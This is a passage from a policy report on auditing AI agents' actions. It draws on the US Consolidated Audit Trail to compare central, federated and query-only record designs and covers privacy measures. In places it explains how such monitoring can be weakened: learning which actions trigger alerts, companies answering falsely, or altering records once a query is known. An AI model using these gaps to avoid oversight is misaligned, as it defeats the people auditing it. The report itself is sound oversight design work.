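The US securities industry has gone much further. On 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, with a temporary loss that Reid and colleagues put at roughly a trillion dollars. Regulators needed months to reconstruct what had happened from the records of many separate firms. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders.

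Brokers have to report each time they receive, change, route, cancel or execute an order. As of 2025, reports were due by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day, and corrections by 8 a.m. on the third trading day after the event. Brokers had to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the US national standard, or within one second for clocks used only for manual orders.

Two compliant clocks can disagree by up to 100 milliseconds, so timestamps alone can't establish the order of events closer together than that. No rule currently limits how far the clocks may drift for agents at different companies.

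The most useful feature for AI agents is probably that the system matches reports from both sides. When one broker routes an order to another, the first reports sending it and the second reports receiving it. If only one report arrives, the system has an unmatched record, and staff know which two companies to ask. Both brokers would have to omit the order to hide it. The check is weaker when a broker accepts a customer's order and never passes it on, because no second broker reports it and only the customer may know that it existed.

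The plan for the system originally set a maximum initial error rate of 5%. For the firm's 14.4 million daily actions, that would allow 720,000 faulty records a day. The SEC's rule defines the rate as a share of the events that the central record has collected, so an order that nobody reported does not count as an error. Like a coverage rate calculated from the firm's own archive, a low error rate is therefore good evidence of the reports' quality but weak evidence of completeness. Checking for missing reports requires matching the records of the two sides and inspecting brokers' own books.

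FINRA can fine brokers for late, missing or inaccurate reports. A missing report is a breach whatever the reason, as in the rule suggested earlier for the firm's own teams.

By 2024 the system cost more than 200 million dollars a year to run, not counting what brokers spent on their own reporting. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how the exchanges and brokers should divide the bill. A similar system for AI agents would raise the same argument over who pays, and it would be harder to design. Stock orders have prices, quantities and standard symbols, while an agent's action might be an email, a shell command or a change to a shared document. Regulators also have a list of who ought to be reporting, because brokers need a licence to trade, but nobody has such a list for companies that run agents.

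### Who may read the records

Wide access would let auditors find patterns that no single company can detect, such as the 300 payments to one account by agents at 30 companies. It would also give some protection against a regulator or operator that is slow, short of staff or too friendly with the companies it watches. Researchers could check published claims about how often agents cause harm.

A firm's event stream reveals its suppliers, prices and plans, and the working habits of its staff. Competitors with access to one another's orders could coordinate prices more easily, which is one of the harms monitoring is supposed to detect. An attacker who read the stream might learn which actions trigger an alert. A central store would also be an attractive target, since one theft could expose thousands of companies.

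After years of objections to collecting investors' details in one database, the SEC reduced the personal data that brokers had to report to the Consolidated Audit Trail. In 2020 it exempted them from reporting social security numbers and full dates of birth, and in 2025 it exempted them from reporting names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators could still group one investor's trades under a coded identifier and ask the broker for the person's name when they needed it.

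Companies could treat agents' events in much the same way. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents work with placeholders, such as a customer code, while separate software inserts the real value only for a recipient entitled to it. Auditors could routinely see the kind of action, the time, the agent and the grant, but would need a specific reason to see an email's text or recipient. The system should also record auditors' requests for these details, because auditors can misuse access.

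If a firm replaces a recipient's address with its hash, an auditor might still be able to identify the address by hashing every address in a business directory and looking for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, and the firm can reveal that value when an investigation requires it. If the firm stores the address separately, it can also delete personal data when legally required without breaking the chain of hashes.

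### Central, federated and query-only designs

In a central design, every company sends its events to one store. In a federated design, each company keeps its own events but uses shared identifiers, formats and signatures, so that an authorised investigator can join the records. In a query-only design, companies keep their records and answer questions about them without handing them over.

| | Central | Federated | Query-only |
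| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a pattern nobody asked about | easiest | possible once records are joined | very difficult |
| Damage from one breach | all companies' events | mostly one company's events | one company's events, or some answers |
| When a company commits to its account | at the reporting deadline | when it signs and shares a checkpoint | possibly only when it answers |
| Main cost | one large store and its protection | agreement on identities and formats | staff and software to answer each question |

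In the case of the 300 payments, an investigator could ask each of the 30 companies how much its agents had paid to the account that day. Each would answer 900 dollars, and the total of 27,000 would reveal the problem without exposing any other payment. But the investigator would first need a reason to ask about that account. Asking would also let every company know which account is under suspicion, and a company involved in the scheme could falsely answer zero.

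A company that shares records only on request can alter them once it knows what is being asked. The Consolidated Audit Trail largely avoids this because brokers have to report by the next morning, usually before anyone knows which orders will matter. Companies in the other two designs can get similar protection by giving an outside party a signed checkpoint every day. They could still leave an event out from the start, but they could no longer remove it after an investigator showed interest.

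Reid and colleagues favour federated infrastructure for companies that share an environment, with some data combined to reveal patterns across the whole population, but they haven't tested it. Federation seems a better starting point than a central store of everything, because most investigations concern a few companies and a single job. Payments are a reasonable exception. Their amounts and recipients are easy to compare, the damage can spread across many companies within minutes, and banks already hold independent records of them. A small central feed with the amount, the time, the paying company and a coded recipient would have been enough to raise an alarm about the 300 payments, without including any of the agents' emails or reasoning.
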